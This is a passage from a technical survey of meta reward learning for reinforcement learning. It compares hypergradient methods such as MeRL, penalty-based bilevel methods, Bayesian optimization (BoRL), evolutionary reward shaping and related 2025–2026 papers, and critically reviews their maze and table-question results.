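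The loss is like a long, narrow valley. Noise makes the parameters bounce between its steep walls, and a smaller step reduces the bouncing immediately. Progress along the gently sloping floor takes many large steps, so it barely shows up in a one-step measure. Since the auxiliary reward's weights partly act as a step size, MeRL may have the same problem. The 2018 paper suggests making short horizons safer by reducing the noise with large batches or evening out the curvature by rescaling the gradient.

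### Ways to look further ahead

The most direct remedy is unrolling, which means taking $K$ policy steps and differentiating through all of them. Let $D_k$ be the derivative of $\theta_k$ with respect to $\phi$. Each policy step changes it to

$$D_{k+1} = D_k + \alpha\big(\nabla^2_{\theta\theta} J_{\text{train}}\,D_k + \nabla^2_{\theta\phi} J_{\text{train}}\big).$$

MeRL starts every round with $D_0 = 0$ and stops at $D_1 = \alpha \nabla^2_{\theta\phi} J_{\text{train}}$. The column of $D_1$ for weight $j$ is the sum $\alpha \sum f_j \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$ from before. With more steps, the term that contains $D_k$ carries the effect of each early change into later ones, but the computer has to store or recompute every intermediate policy.

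The benefit of longer unrolling seems to depend on the problem. In *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2021), researchers tuned the settings of ordinary supervised training and cut the runs to 200 or 1,000 updates, short enough to differentiate from end to end. Differentiating through the whole run gave substantially better final results than looking a few steps ahead on the simpler datasets, but the methods performed much more similarly on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. The researchers speculate that on harder problems the tuning gets stuck in similar local optima whatever its horizon.

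Implicit differentiation ignores the steps and considers only where training ends. At a fully trained policy $\theta^*$ the training gradient is zero. If $\phi$ changes a little, $\theta^*$ has to move so that the gradient stays zero, which gives

$$\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial \phi} = \big(-\nabla^2_{\theta\theta} J_{\text{train}}\big)^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{\theta\phi} J_{\text{train}}.$$

This is MeRL's formula with the step size $\alpha$ replaced by the inverse of the training objective's curvature matrix. The inverse weights directions in which the objective is nearly flat more heavily, because a small change in reward eventually moves the policy a long way in those directions.

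That can reverse the verdict in the two-trajectory example. Suppose the curvature is 1 along the first parameter and 0.05 along the second, so that the inverse multiplies the second parameter's contribution by 20. Trajectory A's feature now has a gradient of $0.2 - 0.4 = -0.2$, and B's has $-0.1 + 0.8 = 0.7$. One step ahead, A was the better trajectory to learn from. With training run to the end, it is B. (The example keeps the same gradients at both points, which real training would not.)

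Unfortunately the matrix is enormous. A network with a million parameters has a curvature matrix with a trillion entries. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it is prohibitively expensive to estimate such second-order terms from sampled trajectories. ("Hessian" is the name for this matrix of second derivatives.)

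They use a penalty method instead. Applied to meta reward learning, it would replace the nested problem with a single one:

$$\max_{\phi,\,\theta}\; J_{\text{val}}(\theta) - \frac{1}{w}\Big[\max_{\bar\theta} J_{\text{train}}(\bar\theta,\phi) - J_{\text{train}}(\theta,\phi)\Big]$$

The bracket measures how far the policy falls short of the best possible score on the auxiliary reward. When $w$ is small, any shortfall incurs a large penalty, so $\theta$ has to stay close to a policy that the auxiliary reward would produce.

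The gradient for $\phi$ then needs no second derivatives. It compares two policies. One, with parameters $\theta^*$, trains on the auxiliary reward alone. The other, with parameters $\theta_w$, trains on the auxiliary reward plus $w$ times validation success. For a linear reward, the gradient for weight $j$ is

$$\frac{1}{w}\sum_{x \in \text{train}} \sum_{a \in B(x)} f_j(a,x)\,\big[\pi_{\theta_w}(a \mid x) - \pi_{\theta^*}(a \mid x)\big].$$

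A feature gains weight if, on the training contexts, the policy with the validation bonus produces it more often than the policy without the bonus. For instance, if the bonus makes the policy use more of the question's words, the reward for using those words goes up.

Zeng and colleagues show that the error in this gradient shrinks in proportion to $w$. But a smaller $w$ brings the two policies closer together, so the method divides a small, noisy difference by a small number. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* attributes the slow convergence of an earlier penalty method to this trade-off.

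### What the theory of bilevel reinforcement learning proves

Several papers from 2026 prove that methods of this kind converge to stationary points, which are values of $\phi$ where the hypergradient is zero. A stationary point may be the best reward of its form, only a local optimum, or neither.

Zeng and colleagues update the reward and both policies together, with the smallest steps for the reward, and gradually reduce the entropy bonus toward zero during training. They measure the error $\epsilon$ as the squared length of the hypergradient and prove that about $\epsilon^{-10}$ samples are enough. This guarantee is very weak, since halving the error can take a thousand times as many samples. If the entropy bonus stays fixed, as it does in MeRL, the bound improves to $\epsilon^{-3}$, so halving the error takes eight times as many.

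They also tested the algorithm on placing a goal in a 10 × 10 grid and on training a small language model to write cheerful tweets. One baseline updated the reward while ignoring its effect on the policy, and got stuck at worse solutions. In meta reward learning, that baseline would have no gradient for updating the reward, because validation success depends on the reward only through the policy.

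The $\epsilon^{-2}$ bound in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* is better still. The method avoids the curvature matrix by using the known form of the best policy under an entropy bonus, which in a single context is proportional to $e^{R_\phi/\tau}$. For a linear reward, taking the logarithm and differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi^*(a \mid x)}{\partial \phi_j} = \frac{1}{\tau}\Big(f_j(a,x)\,R(a \mid x) - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi^*}\big[f_j(a',x)\,R(a' \mid x)\big]\Big).$$

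Raising a feature's weight makes a successful trajectory more probable if it has more of that feature than the average trajectory, with failures counted as zero. The paper extends this to tasks with rewards at many steps. A real network cannot represent every such policy, so the theorem includes an error that more data will not remove.

Both results assume a version of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the training gradient to be large whenever the policy is far from the best one, so that training cannot stall at a mediocre policy. This is a strong assumption for a policy that writes programs, because a policy that gives the most-gold program a probability of 0.9999 has hardly any gradient, even if the auxiliary reward ranks the most-silver program far above it. Zeng and colleagues derive the condition for simple policies that keep the probability of every action above some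 minimum, but the guarantee weakens as that minimum falls.

Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses*, drop the condition. They define the outer objective as the expected performance of the policy that a particular training algorithm returns, rather than that of the ideal trained policy. This is closer to what a researcher can measure. It also avoids the problem that $\theta^*(\phi)$ is undefined when several policies are equally good on the inner problem.

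To get the gradient, the method replaces every reward $r$ between $-1$ and $1$ during training with a random value of $+2$ or $-2$, with probabilities chosen so that the average is still $r$. For example, a reward of 0.5 becomes $+2$ with probability 0.625 and $-2$ with probability 0.375. The reward parameters then affect training only through these probabilities. After a complete run, the algorithm compares the resulting policy with the initial one. If the resulting policy is better, the algorithm changes the parameters to make the sampled rewards more probable. In effect, this is REINFORCE with a whole training run in place of a trajectory.

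The gradient estimate is correct on average, without the bias that a short horizon introduces, and it doesn't require differentiating through the policy's updates. But each run yields only one noisy estimate, so tuning even a handful of weights takes many runs. The bound is about $\epsilon^{-8}$ samples when the errors of both loops shrink together, so halving both errors can take 256 times as many samples. The proof also assumes a simulator that can return to any state it has visited.

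Little of this theory applies directly to held-out tasks. Zeng and colleagues analyse simple policies with separate parameters for every state, and they require every state to have some chance of being the starting point in training. No state is held out, and if one were, training on the others would teach the policy nothing about what to do there. The formula with $e^{R_\phi/\tau}$ describes how a policy responds in the contexts where it receives the reward. In meta reward learning, the policy never trains on the validation contexts, and its behaviour there changes only because the same network handles both training and validation contexts. Saxena and Aggarwal come closest, because their outer objective can be any sufficiently smooth function of the returned policy's parameters, which could include validation success. Even then, the theorem would apply to the score on the validation set,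 not to success on new tasks.

### Feedback tuned to the learner

*RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (Singh, Sredharan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two-level structure to train a critic, a language model that comments on the answers of another model, the actor. The method is called Bi-NAC, short for Bilevel Natural Language Actor-Critic. The actor attempts a problem, the critic writes feedback on the attempt, and the actor tries again. An automatic checker scores the second attempt as right or wrong. The critic is trained to maximize the actor's success after the actor has adapted to the feedback, so a true but unhelpful comment earns no reward.

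Bi-NAC addresses sparse reward. GRPO, a common algorithm for training on outcome reward, samples a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If all the answers fail, the model learns nothing from that group. When Singh and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters on programming problems, 74% of the groups gave no learning signal.

On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, a Bi-NAC actor and critic with a billion parameters each scored 46.56%, while a single three-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO scored 41.43%. This comparison favors Bi-NAC because its actor gets feedback and a second attempt. In a test with a different small model, a second attempt raised accuracy from 62.4% to 65.6% without Bi-NAC training and to 70.2% with it, so the training helps but accounts for only part of the gain.

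Bi-NAC uses a penalty method like the one above. Removing the penalty term while still training both models lowered the MATH-500 score from 46.6% to 41.8%. This is slightly puzzling, because the actor and the critic have the same objective on the same problems. Solving a bilevel problem whose two levels share an objective is equivalent to maximising that objective over both sets of parameters at once. The penalty term can therefore improve the course of training, but it cannot change which solution is best.

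Unlike meta reward learning, Bi-NAC has no separate validation split, so its objective doesn't penalize feedback that leads the actor to a right answer for the wrong reason.

### Gradients compared with an expert's

*Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (Zheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) addresses the tie between correct answers that would otherwise earn the same reward. Its method, Gradient-Aligned Reward, gives a bonus to correct answers that would train the model in much the same way as an expert's solution to the same problem.

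The calculation uses only the model's last layer. For each token of a correct answer, it takes the gradient of the prediction loss with respect to that layer's input and multiplies it, entry by entry, by the input. Averaging these products over tokens and scaling the result to length 1 gives one vector per answer. The score is the cosine between this vector and the corresponding vector for the expert's solution. A correct answer earns 1, plus half the amount by which its score exceeds the average among correct answers to that problem. Wrong answers get neither, so correctness gates the bonus here too.

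Gradient-Aligned Reward's calculation resembles MeRL's hypergradient. MeRL multiplies the gradient of a stored success by the gradient of validation success, while Gradient-Aligned Reward multiplies a summary of an answer's gradient by a summary of an expert solution's gradient. The expert solution replaces the validation set as the standard for what is worth learning. This makes the method much simpler, with no outer loop or reward parameters to tune, but it requires a worked solution for every training problem, whereas MeRL requires only final answers.

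Zheng and colleagues trained two base models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on about 10,000 problems from a collection that already includes solutions. They sampled 16 answers per problem and averaged the results over 10 training runs. These are the success rates for a single attempt, in percent:

| Benchmark | 4B, GRPO | 4B, with the bonus | 8B, GRPO | 8B, with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-AnswerBench | 7.96 | 8.76 | 6.99 | 8.14 |
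| HMMT 2025 | 3.83 | 5.00 | 4.50 | 6.00 |
| AIME 2026 | 6.83 | 8.50 | 8.00 | 9.17 |

The gains are consistent but small in absolute terms, between 0.8 and 1.7 points. The bonus added 8.3% to the time per training step. The 4B model also improved on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, from 28.31% to 30.88%, although it had trained only on mathematics. When the researchers removed the outcome reward and kept only the alignment score, performance fell well below that of ordinary GRPO. Similarity to an expert helped rank right answers but could not replace checking whether they were correct.

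The method can penalize correct answers that differ from the expert's. On six training problems with clearly different solution methods, answers that used the expert's method scored 0.45 on average, while correct answers that used another method scored 0.13. Zheng and colleagues prove that the bonus never reduces a correct answer's reward below 1. But GRPO compares each answer's reward with its group's average. If all 16 answers are correct and some earn a bonus, that average is above 1, and training lowers the probability of the answers that earn exactly 1. These can include valid but unusual proofs as well as lucky guesses.

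## Tuning the reward by trial and a model of the scores

BoRL, the other version from 2019, needs no hypergradient. It picks a setting of $\phi$, trains a policy with it and measures the policy's validation accuracy. It then uses a statistical model of all the scores so far to choose the next setting. This approach, Bayesian optimization, suits problems where each evaluation is slow and gives no derivative. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) puts its usual limits at about 20 numbers to tune and a few hundred evaluations. BoRL tunes 11 numbers for table questions and 18 for the maze.

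### One trial of BoRL

BoRL starts with a buffer of successful trajectories for the training contexts. Trial $k$ then goes as follows:

1. Choose a setting $\phi_k$ by maximizing an acquisition function, a formula that rates how useful it would be to try each possible setting.
2. Rank the stored successes for each training context by their auxiliary reward and keep only the highest-ranked.
3. Train a policy for a fixed number of steps on the successes that remain. If the policy finds a new success that outranks everything kept for its context, add it.
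4. Measure the policy's accuracy $v_k$ on the validation set.
5. Add the pair $(\phi_k, v_k)$ to the record and update the model.

BoRL uses the auxiliary reward as a filter. In the medal example, it keeps the most-silver program, which has an auxiliary reward of 0.8, and drops the two spurious programs, which have 0.3 each, so the policy does not train on them. If another trial gives matched columns a weight of −1, the most-gold and best-rank programs get the highest auxiliary reward and the policy learns from them instead. The policy's validation accuracy should then be poor, and the model will predict low scores for similar settings.

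As Agarwal and colleagues write the algorithm, the policy trains on the plain outcome reward after filtering. Only the order of the auxiliary rewards matters, so multiplying every weight by ten changes nothing, and a negative weighted sum cannot train the policy to avoid right answers. But the filter is stricter than MeRL's weighting, because BoRL discards the correct program if it ranks second for a question, whereas the policy would usually still learn from it under MeRL.

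Filtering also explains why a gradient would not help here. A tiny change in $\phi$ usually leaves every ranking unchanged, so the policy trains on the same successes. Apart from the randomness of training, validation accuracy is a step function of $\phi$, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. With thousands of training questions, the steps are presumably small, and a smooth model of the scores is a reasonable approximation.

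On the table questions, Agarwal and colleagues took the few highest-scoring settings, trained five policies with each, and chose the setting with the best average validation accuracy. A setting that had scored well because of one lucky run would probably rank lower after this step, but choosing among hundreds of trials on one validation set carries other risks.

### Predicting the score of an untried reward

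The model in step 5 is a Gaussian process, which assumes that the scores at any finite set of settings jointly follow a normal distribution. Before any trials, every setting has the same expected score $m$ and the same variance $s^2$. A function called the kernel gives the covariance between the scores at two settings. This covariance is high when the settings are close together, so the score from one trial helps predict the scores at nearby settings.

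Let $v$ be the list of scores so far, $K$ the matrix of covariances among the tried settings, and $k$ the list of covariances between those settings and a new one, $\phi$. Two training runs with the same $\phi$ rarely score the same, so the model also includes a noise variance $\nu$. The predicted score at $\phi$ is then normal, with mean and variance

$$\mu(\phi) = m + k^{\top}(K + \nu I)^{-1}(v - m), \qquad \sigma^2(\phi) = s^2 - k^{\top}(K + \nu I)^{-1}k.$$

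After a single trial without noise, this reduces to something one can do by hand. Suppose the model initially expects an accuracy of 0.725 everywhere, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the first trial scores 0.75. For a new setting whose score has a correlation of 0.6 with the first, the predicted mean moves 0.6 of the way towards the observed score:

$$0.725 + 0.6 \times (0.75 - 0.725) = 0.74.$$

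The standard deviation shrinks to $0.05 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.6^2} = 0.04$. At a setting far from the first, where the correlation is near 0, the prediction would stay at about 0.725 with a standard deviation of 0.05.

The kernel determines these correlations. Agarwal and colleagues use a Matérn kernel with a separate length scale for each weight. They do not specify which member of the Matérn family they chose, but a common one comes from Snoek, Larochelle and Adams (2012), in *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms*:

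$$k(\phi,\phi') = s^2\Big(1 + \sqrt{5}\,r + \tfrac{5}{3}r^2\Big)e^{-\sqrt{5}\,r}, \qquad r^2 = \sum_j \frac{(\phi_j - \phi'_j)^2}{\ell_j^2}.$$

Here $r$ is the distance between the two settings, with the difference in each weight $j$ divided by that weight's length scale $\ell_j$. The correlation is 0.83 at a distance of 0.5, 0.52 at 1 and 0.14 at 2. Snoek and colleagues prefer this kernel to the more familiar squared exponential, which assumes functions that are unrealistically smooth for practical tuning.

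The separate length scales let the model treat some weights as more important than others. Suppose the length scale is 0.5 for the weight on program length and 5 for the weight on dates, because few questions mention a date. Changing the first weight by 0.5 lowers the correlation between the old and new scores to 0.52. The same change in the second weight leaves it at 0.99, so the model predicts almost the same score and a trial to test the difference would probably reveal little. The algorithm can estimate the length scales from the recorded scores, either by choosing the values that make those scores most probable or by averaging its decisions over many plausible values, which Snoek and colleagues found more reliable.

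### Choosing the next trial

BoRL's acquisition function is expected improvement, the average amount by which a new score would exceed the best score so far, $v^*$, counting any lower score as an improvement of zero. For a normal prediction it has a closed form:

$$\text{EI}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, v - v^*)\big] = (\mu - v^*)\,P(z) + \sigma\,p(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu - v^*}{\sigma}.$$

In this formula, $v$ is the score the new trial would give, $P(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $p(z)$ is its density at $z$. The first term favours settings with a high predicted score, and the second those whose score is uncertain.

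Suppose the best validation accuracy so far is 0.75. Candidate A lies among settings that BoRL has already explored well. Candidate B is the new setting from the one-trial example, with a mean of 0.74 and a deviation of 0.04.

| Candidate | Mean | Deviation | $z$ | Chance of beating 0.75 | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.76 | 0.01 | 1 | 84% | 0.0108 |
| B | 0.74 | 0.04 | −0.25 | 40% | 0.0115 |

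BoRL tries B first, even though its predicted score is below the current best. B is less likely than A to beat 0.75, but when it does, its average margin is 0.029, compared with 0.013 for A. A rule that maximized the chance of any improvement would choose A and tend to make small gains. If B then scores 0.70, that result also lowers the predictions for all the settings around B.

Agarwal and colleagues use a batched form of the algorithm, which proposes several settings at once so that their policies can train in parallel. Plain expected improvement would keep proposing the same setting until its score arrived. Snoek and colleagues avoid this by averaging expected improvement over the scores that unfinished trials might return.

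### What the trials buy and what they cost

BoRL can optimize any score a computer can measure, such as beam search accuracy on the table questions. It therefore needs no validation buffer, so spurious programs in one cannot mislead it. It also avoids MeRL's bias from looking only one step ahead.

BoRL's search is also global, because it can use the model to jump to a distant setting, while MeRL only makes local improvements from its starting point. BoRL is still not guaranteed to find the best reward. Trying every combination of two values for each of 11 weights would take 2,048 trials, so BoRL depends heavily on the model's predictions for untried settings. BoRL is also easier to implement, because open-source libraries for this kind of search are widely available.

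Each BoRL trial requires a whole training run. Agarwal and colleagues ran 384 trials on WikiSQL, 512 on WikiTableQuestions and 2,064 in the maze. MeRL adjusts its weights within a single run, but someone still has to choose its step sizes and entropy bonus, which takes extra runs. On the table benchmarks, Agarwal and colleagues tried 30 random settings, so BoRL took roughly 13 to 17 times as many runs as MeRL. In the maze the ratio was about 20. BoRL still scored below MeRL on all three tasks.

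BoRL needs more compute than MeRL because it gets less information from each run. A BoRL trial returns one score for one setting of the reward's weights, while MeRL's hypergradient gives a direction for changing every weight after every policy step. This gap widens as the reward gets more complicated. MeRL's derivative would still exist if the reward were a neural network with thousands of parameters, far more than the 20 or so that Bayesian optimization usually handles.

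BoRL also keeps the same reward throughout a training run, so it could not, for example, favour short programs early on and relax that preference once the policy was competent. Because the reward is fixed, BoRL provides evidence that a policy trained on its final $\phi$ from a known starting point does well, whereas MeRL provides no such evidence for its final $\phi$.

Tuning software has improved since 2019. Agarwal and colleagues ran BoRL on Google's tuning service, Vizier. *The Vizier Gaussian Process Bandit Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that several years of work have improved the service's algorithm considerably. Better search may reduce the number of trials, but it does not reduce the computation each one takes. In *Optimal Reward Shaping* (2026), a case study of automatic car parking, an outer optimizer sets 11 reward parameters and three settings of the learning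 algorithm. Each trial is a training run of 10 million simulated steps, followed by 1,000 validation attempts from random starting positions. At that rate, 384 trials would take nearly four billion training steps.

### Evolving a reward for simulated robots

Usaratniwart and colleagues also tune a reward using only validation scores, but with an evolution strategy instead of a Gaussian process. Their method, Generalization via Evolutionary Reward Shaping (GERS), was published in June 2026. For their walking robots, a gait that works only at normal friction is the counterpart of the most-gold program.

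The evolution strategy, CMA-ES, keeps a normal distribution over the reward weights. In each generation it samples candidates, ranks them by score and moves the centre of the distribution towards the best ones. It also stretches the distribution in directions where good candidates have appeared. Usaratniwart and colleagues chose it partly because it needs only scores, which are all that their validation worlds return, and partly because a generation's candidates can all train at the same time.

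The four tasks, from the physics simulator MuJoCo, are balancing a pendulum on a cart and moving a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "half-cheetah" and a four-legged "ant". The 25 validation worlds multiply the torso's mass and the floor's friction by factors between 0.1 and 3. For the pendulum, they change gravity instead of friction.

GERS first trains a policy for 30 million steps in the standard world on the ordinary reward, using PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Each generation then has three stages:

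1. CMA-ES proposes 60 settings of the reward weights.
2. Sixty copies of the current policy train for 81,920 steps each in the standard world, every copy on its own reward.
3. Each copy gets four attempts in each validation world, scored by the ordinary reward. The scores update CMA-ES, and the best copy becomes the starting policy for the next generation.

All the copies in a generation face the same starting positions, so their scores are comparable. The next generation gets new starting positions. GERS always continues from the best copy of the current generation, even if a copy from an earlier generation scored higher, because that higher score may be partly luck.

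Because each candidate continues from the previous policy, it takes much less compute than a BoRL trial, but the reward changes while the policy learns, as in MeRL. After 100 generations, the surviving policy has trained for about 8 million extra steps on a succession of rewards, so the final reward may not suit a new policy either. The whole search still takes a lot of compute, at 6,000 short training runs and about 490 million steps.

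Usaratniwart and colleagues compared GERS with the initial policy and with domain randomization, a standard remedy that trains the policy in many varied worlds. They trained the domain-randomization policy for 50 million steps in the standard world and all 25 validation worlds, with full access to what happened in them. The table gives the average total reward in 100 new worlds, with the standard deviation over five runs.

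| Task | Ordinary training | Domain randomization | GERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 527 ± 83 | 907 ± 39 | 927 ± 49 |
| Hopper | 622 ± 125 | 1,260 ± 298 | 1,674 ± 177 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,563 ± 1,462 | 4,956 ± 1,759 | 3,992 ± 619 |
| Ant | 2,155 ± 456 | 2,741 ± 511 | 2,566 ± 373 |

GERS had a higher average than ordinary training on every task and did about as well overall as domain randomization. That is a good result for a method that never trains in the validation worlds, though GERS used nearly ten times as many training steps as domain randomization.

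None of the differences is statistically significant after correcting for eight comparisons, but five runs per method were too few for any difference to reach significance. The smallest p-value this test can produce with that many runs is 2/252, or 0.0079, which is above the corrected threshold of 0.00625. GERS reached that minimum against ordinary training on the pendulum and the hopper, where every GERS run beat every ordinary run. The evidence for the half-cheetah and the ant is weaker.

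It is less clear that tuning the reward made the policy robust. Training is random, so 60 copies of a policy would end up different even if they all trained on the same reward. Picking the best copy in the validation worlds, and doing so a hundred times, could produce a robust policy without any change to the reward. Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing it by running GERS with a fixed reward, but they have not done so. Until someone does, GERS is decent evidence that validation scores can steer a policy towards behaviour that transfers, but much weaker evidence that tuning the reward causes this.

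The search also failed to converge. Validation scores rose and then levelled off, but the distribution over reward weights stayed wide, so the final weights are not a precise estimate of the best reward. Usaratniwart and colleagues attribute the wide spread to short training runs, whose noisy scores misranked the candidates. Longer runs would make the ranking more reliable, but would also give each policy more time to overfit to the standard world.

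A further test used multipliers up to 4.5, beyond the range of the validation worlds. On most tasks the policies still did well when only one quantity went above 3, but they did much worse when both did. All four tasks give rewards at every step, so the experiments don't show whether GERS would work with a sparse reward.

### Spreading a reward over the words of an answer

*Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies Bayesian optimization to language models trained with a reward model. A reward model is a function fitted to judgements, usually by people, about which of two answers is better. It normally gives one score to a complete answer. The policy receives that score at the last token (a word or piece of a word), so it must learn which parts of the answer earned the score.

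Koo and colleagues spread the score over the tokens. They estimate each token's contribution with SHAP and LIME, which measure how the output changes when parts of the input are hidden. They also use the reward model's attention, which is the weight it places on each token internally. The outer loop tunes what share of the score to distribute according to each of these three signals and what share to leave undistributed, with the shares adding up to 1. Koo and colleagues argue that this scheme leaves the best policy unchanged, like the potential-based hints of Ng, Harada and Russell. If so, the tuning can help the policy learn but cannot break a tie between a purposeful and an accidental success.

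The search has only 25 trials. The first five are spread evenly over the possible weights, and a Gaussian process chooses the other 20, using a version of expected improvement designed for noisy scores. Each trial trains on 80 examples and, to save time, starts from the best policy found so far. A late trial may therefore score well because of its starting policy, but the Gaussian process treats the score as depending only on the weights. Koo and colleagues train a fresh policy with the best weights at the end, so the final results don't benefit from this head start.

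They tested the method on two collections of prompts and rated answers, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. The score in the table is the reward model's average on test prompts. The win rate, adjusted for length, is how often another language model, GPT-4 Turbo, chose the trained policy's answer over the untrained policy's on a separate benchmark.

| How the reward is spread | HH-RLHF score | HH-RLHF win rate | UltraFeedback score | UltraFeedback win rate |
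|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on the last token | 5.94 | 48.7% | 4.35 | 57.6% |
| SHAP, fixed weights | 5.91 | 54.0% | 4.46 | 53.8% |
| SHAP, tuned | 5.99 | 55.8% | 4.37 | 60.8% |
| LIME, fixed weights | 5.86 | 54.4% | 4.46 | 59.2% |
| LIME, tuned | 6.26 | 57.6% | 4.37 | 56.7% |
| SHAP and LIME, tuned | 6.58 | 56.3% | 4.51 | 64.8% |
| SHAP, LIME and attention, tuned | 5.74 | 51.0% | 4.44 | 59.6% |

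The tuned combination of SHAP and LIME beat the usual reward by 7 to 8 percentage points in win rate on both collections. It is hard to tell how much of that gain comes from tuning, because Koo and colleagues report no combination with fixed weights. They do report each signal alone with and without tuning, and those results are mixed. On HH-RLHF, tuning improved both the score and the win rate. On UltraFeedback, it lowered the score for both signals, and it raised the win rate for SHAP but lowered it for LIME.

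Adding attention as a third signal worsened the results on every measure in the table. A perfect search could match the two-signal result by giving attention a weight of zero, so Koo and colleagues attribute the drop to the search, which had to tune more weights without more trials. Agarwal and colleagues used at least 15 times as many trials to tune 11 weights.

The validation score in this method is the reward model's own average score on held-out prompts. This is a much weaker check than testing on new tables, which exposes a policy that has learned the most-gold rule. A reward model that overrates long answers will also overrate them on held-out prompts, so a policy that pads its answers will get a high validation score. The win rates come from a different judge and are more informative, but the outer loop does not use them.

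### Letting a language model write the features

In all of these methods, people decide what the reward can take into account, and the search only sets the weights. In URDP, the method from *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a language model instead writes the terms of a robot's reward as code. Bayesian optimization sets the size of each term, and the language model then revises the code based on the results.

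On 20 simulated tasks for two robot hands, URDP's rewards led to an average success rate of 67.5%, compared with 45.9% for rewards written by human experts. Eureka, an earlier method in which the language model also chooses the numbers, reached 46.6% with the same number of simulated training runs. URDP did worse when Yang and colleagues let the language model choose the numbers instead, which suggests that numerical search helps.

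URDP evaluates each reward by success on the same task the language model wrote it for, so it has no specific defence against policies that fail on new tasks. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) adds a validation set to a similar scheme. It uses Bayesian optimization to tune the numbers in each reward program on training data, and the language model then revises the programs that score best on validation data.

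## What the maze and table-question experiments showed

Agarwal and colleagues tested both versions of meta reward learning in a small maze and on two sets of questions about Wikipedia tables. They ran each method five times with identical settings, and the scores below are mean percentages over those runs, ± one standard deviation. The policies for the table questions were small recurrent networks, as the work came just before pretrained language models became the usual starting point for this task.

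### A maze with the correct path already in memory

The maze is a 7 × 7 grid with 14 deadly traps in random places and a goal in one of the four corners. The instruction describes an optimal path that avoids the traps, and the agent earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the goal within a set number of steps. Agarwal and colleagues generated 300 mazes, 240 for training and 60 for validation, and tested the agents on another 300 of the same kind.

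The maze experiment was designed to remove the search problem. Every agent learned from a fixed buffer that already held the correct trajectory for each maze. A fixed number of spurious trajectories per maze, which reach the goal without following the instruction, were added to make the reward underspecified. The experiment therefore tests only how well an agent chooses among trajectories that reach the goal.

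| What the agent trained on | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward, spurious trajectories included | 73.0 ± 3.4 | 69.8 ± 2.5 |
| The same, with BoRL's auxiliary reward | 75.3 ± 1.6 | 72.3 ± 2.2 |
| The same, with MeRL's auxiliary reward | 83.0 ± 3.6 | 74.5 ± 2.5 |
| Correct trajectories only | 95.7 ± 1.3 | 92.6 ± 1.0 |

All four agents succeeded in about 100% of the training mazes. In the 300 new mazes, the agent trained on outcome reward failed about 91 times and the agent that saw only correct trajectories failed about 22 times. The two agents had the same architecture, training mazes and near-perfect training score, so the gap of about 23 percentage points in their success rates on new mazes is the paper's clearest evidence that spurious trajectories, which succeed by accident, do harm.

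MeRL brought the failures down to about 77 and BoRL to about 83. In points, MeRL gained 4.7 of a possible 22.8, or about a fifth of the gap, and BoRL gained about a ninth. Agarwal and colleagues write that MeRL lets them "bridge the gap" between the underspecified reward and the ideal one, which is too strong for a method that leaves four fifths of the gap open. (On the validation mazes, which MeRL used to tune its reward, it closed 44%.)

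The MeRL gain is about three standard errors, so it is probably real, while BoRL's is under two and could be due to chance. Some of MeRL's gain may come from having more training than the others, since its agent started from a policy already trained on the outcome reward and then trained for another 5,000 passes through the data. However, a policy that already succeeds in every training maze has little left to learn from the outcome reward.

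The features don't seem to be the reason the figure was only a fifth. An auxiliary reward with positive weight on the four correct pairings of a word with a move, such as "Right" with right, and no weight on anything else would rank the correct trajectory first or tied for first in every maze, because that trajectory matches all four counts. The features for pairs of words could break most of the ties. So a good setting of $\phi$ existed, but either the outer loop did not find it with 60 validation mazes, or it came too late for a policy that had already learned from the spurious trajectories. The published scores aren't enough to tell which.

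### Searching widely before choosing

On the table questions, a search has to fill the buffer. Agarwal and colleagues also improved this search, calling the new version MAPOX ("MAPO eXploratory"), and ran BoRL and MeRL on top of it. Any comparison of MeRL with plain MAPO therefore measures the combined effect of the better search and the learned reward.

MAPOX exploits an asymmetry in the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

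$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a)\,\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

Each term is weighted by $p$, so the divergence is large if $q$ gives very little probability to something common under $p$. Anything that never happens under $p$ adds nothing.

Let $\pi^*$ be an ideal policy that divides its probability equally among the $N$ successful trajectories in a context. Putting it first gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi) = -\log N - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}^+(x)} \log \pi(a \mid x).$$

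If the policy $\pi$ gives even one success a probability near zero, the logarithm of that probability is a large negative number, which makes the divergence large. Minimizing the divergence therefore pushes the policy to avoid giving any success a near-zero probability. This is equivalent to maximizing the average log-probability of the successes, an objective known as iterative maximum likelihood (IML). In practice, the average is taken over a buffer of successes, and the policy adds new ones as it trains.

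To reverse the order, $\pi^*$ has to give failures a little probability, or the divergence would be infinite for any policy that ever fails. Making $\pi^*$ proportional to $e^{R/\tau}$ does this, and the result is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) = \log Z - \frac{1}{\tau}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,R(a) + \tau H(\pi)\Big],$$

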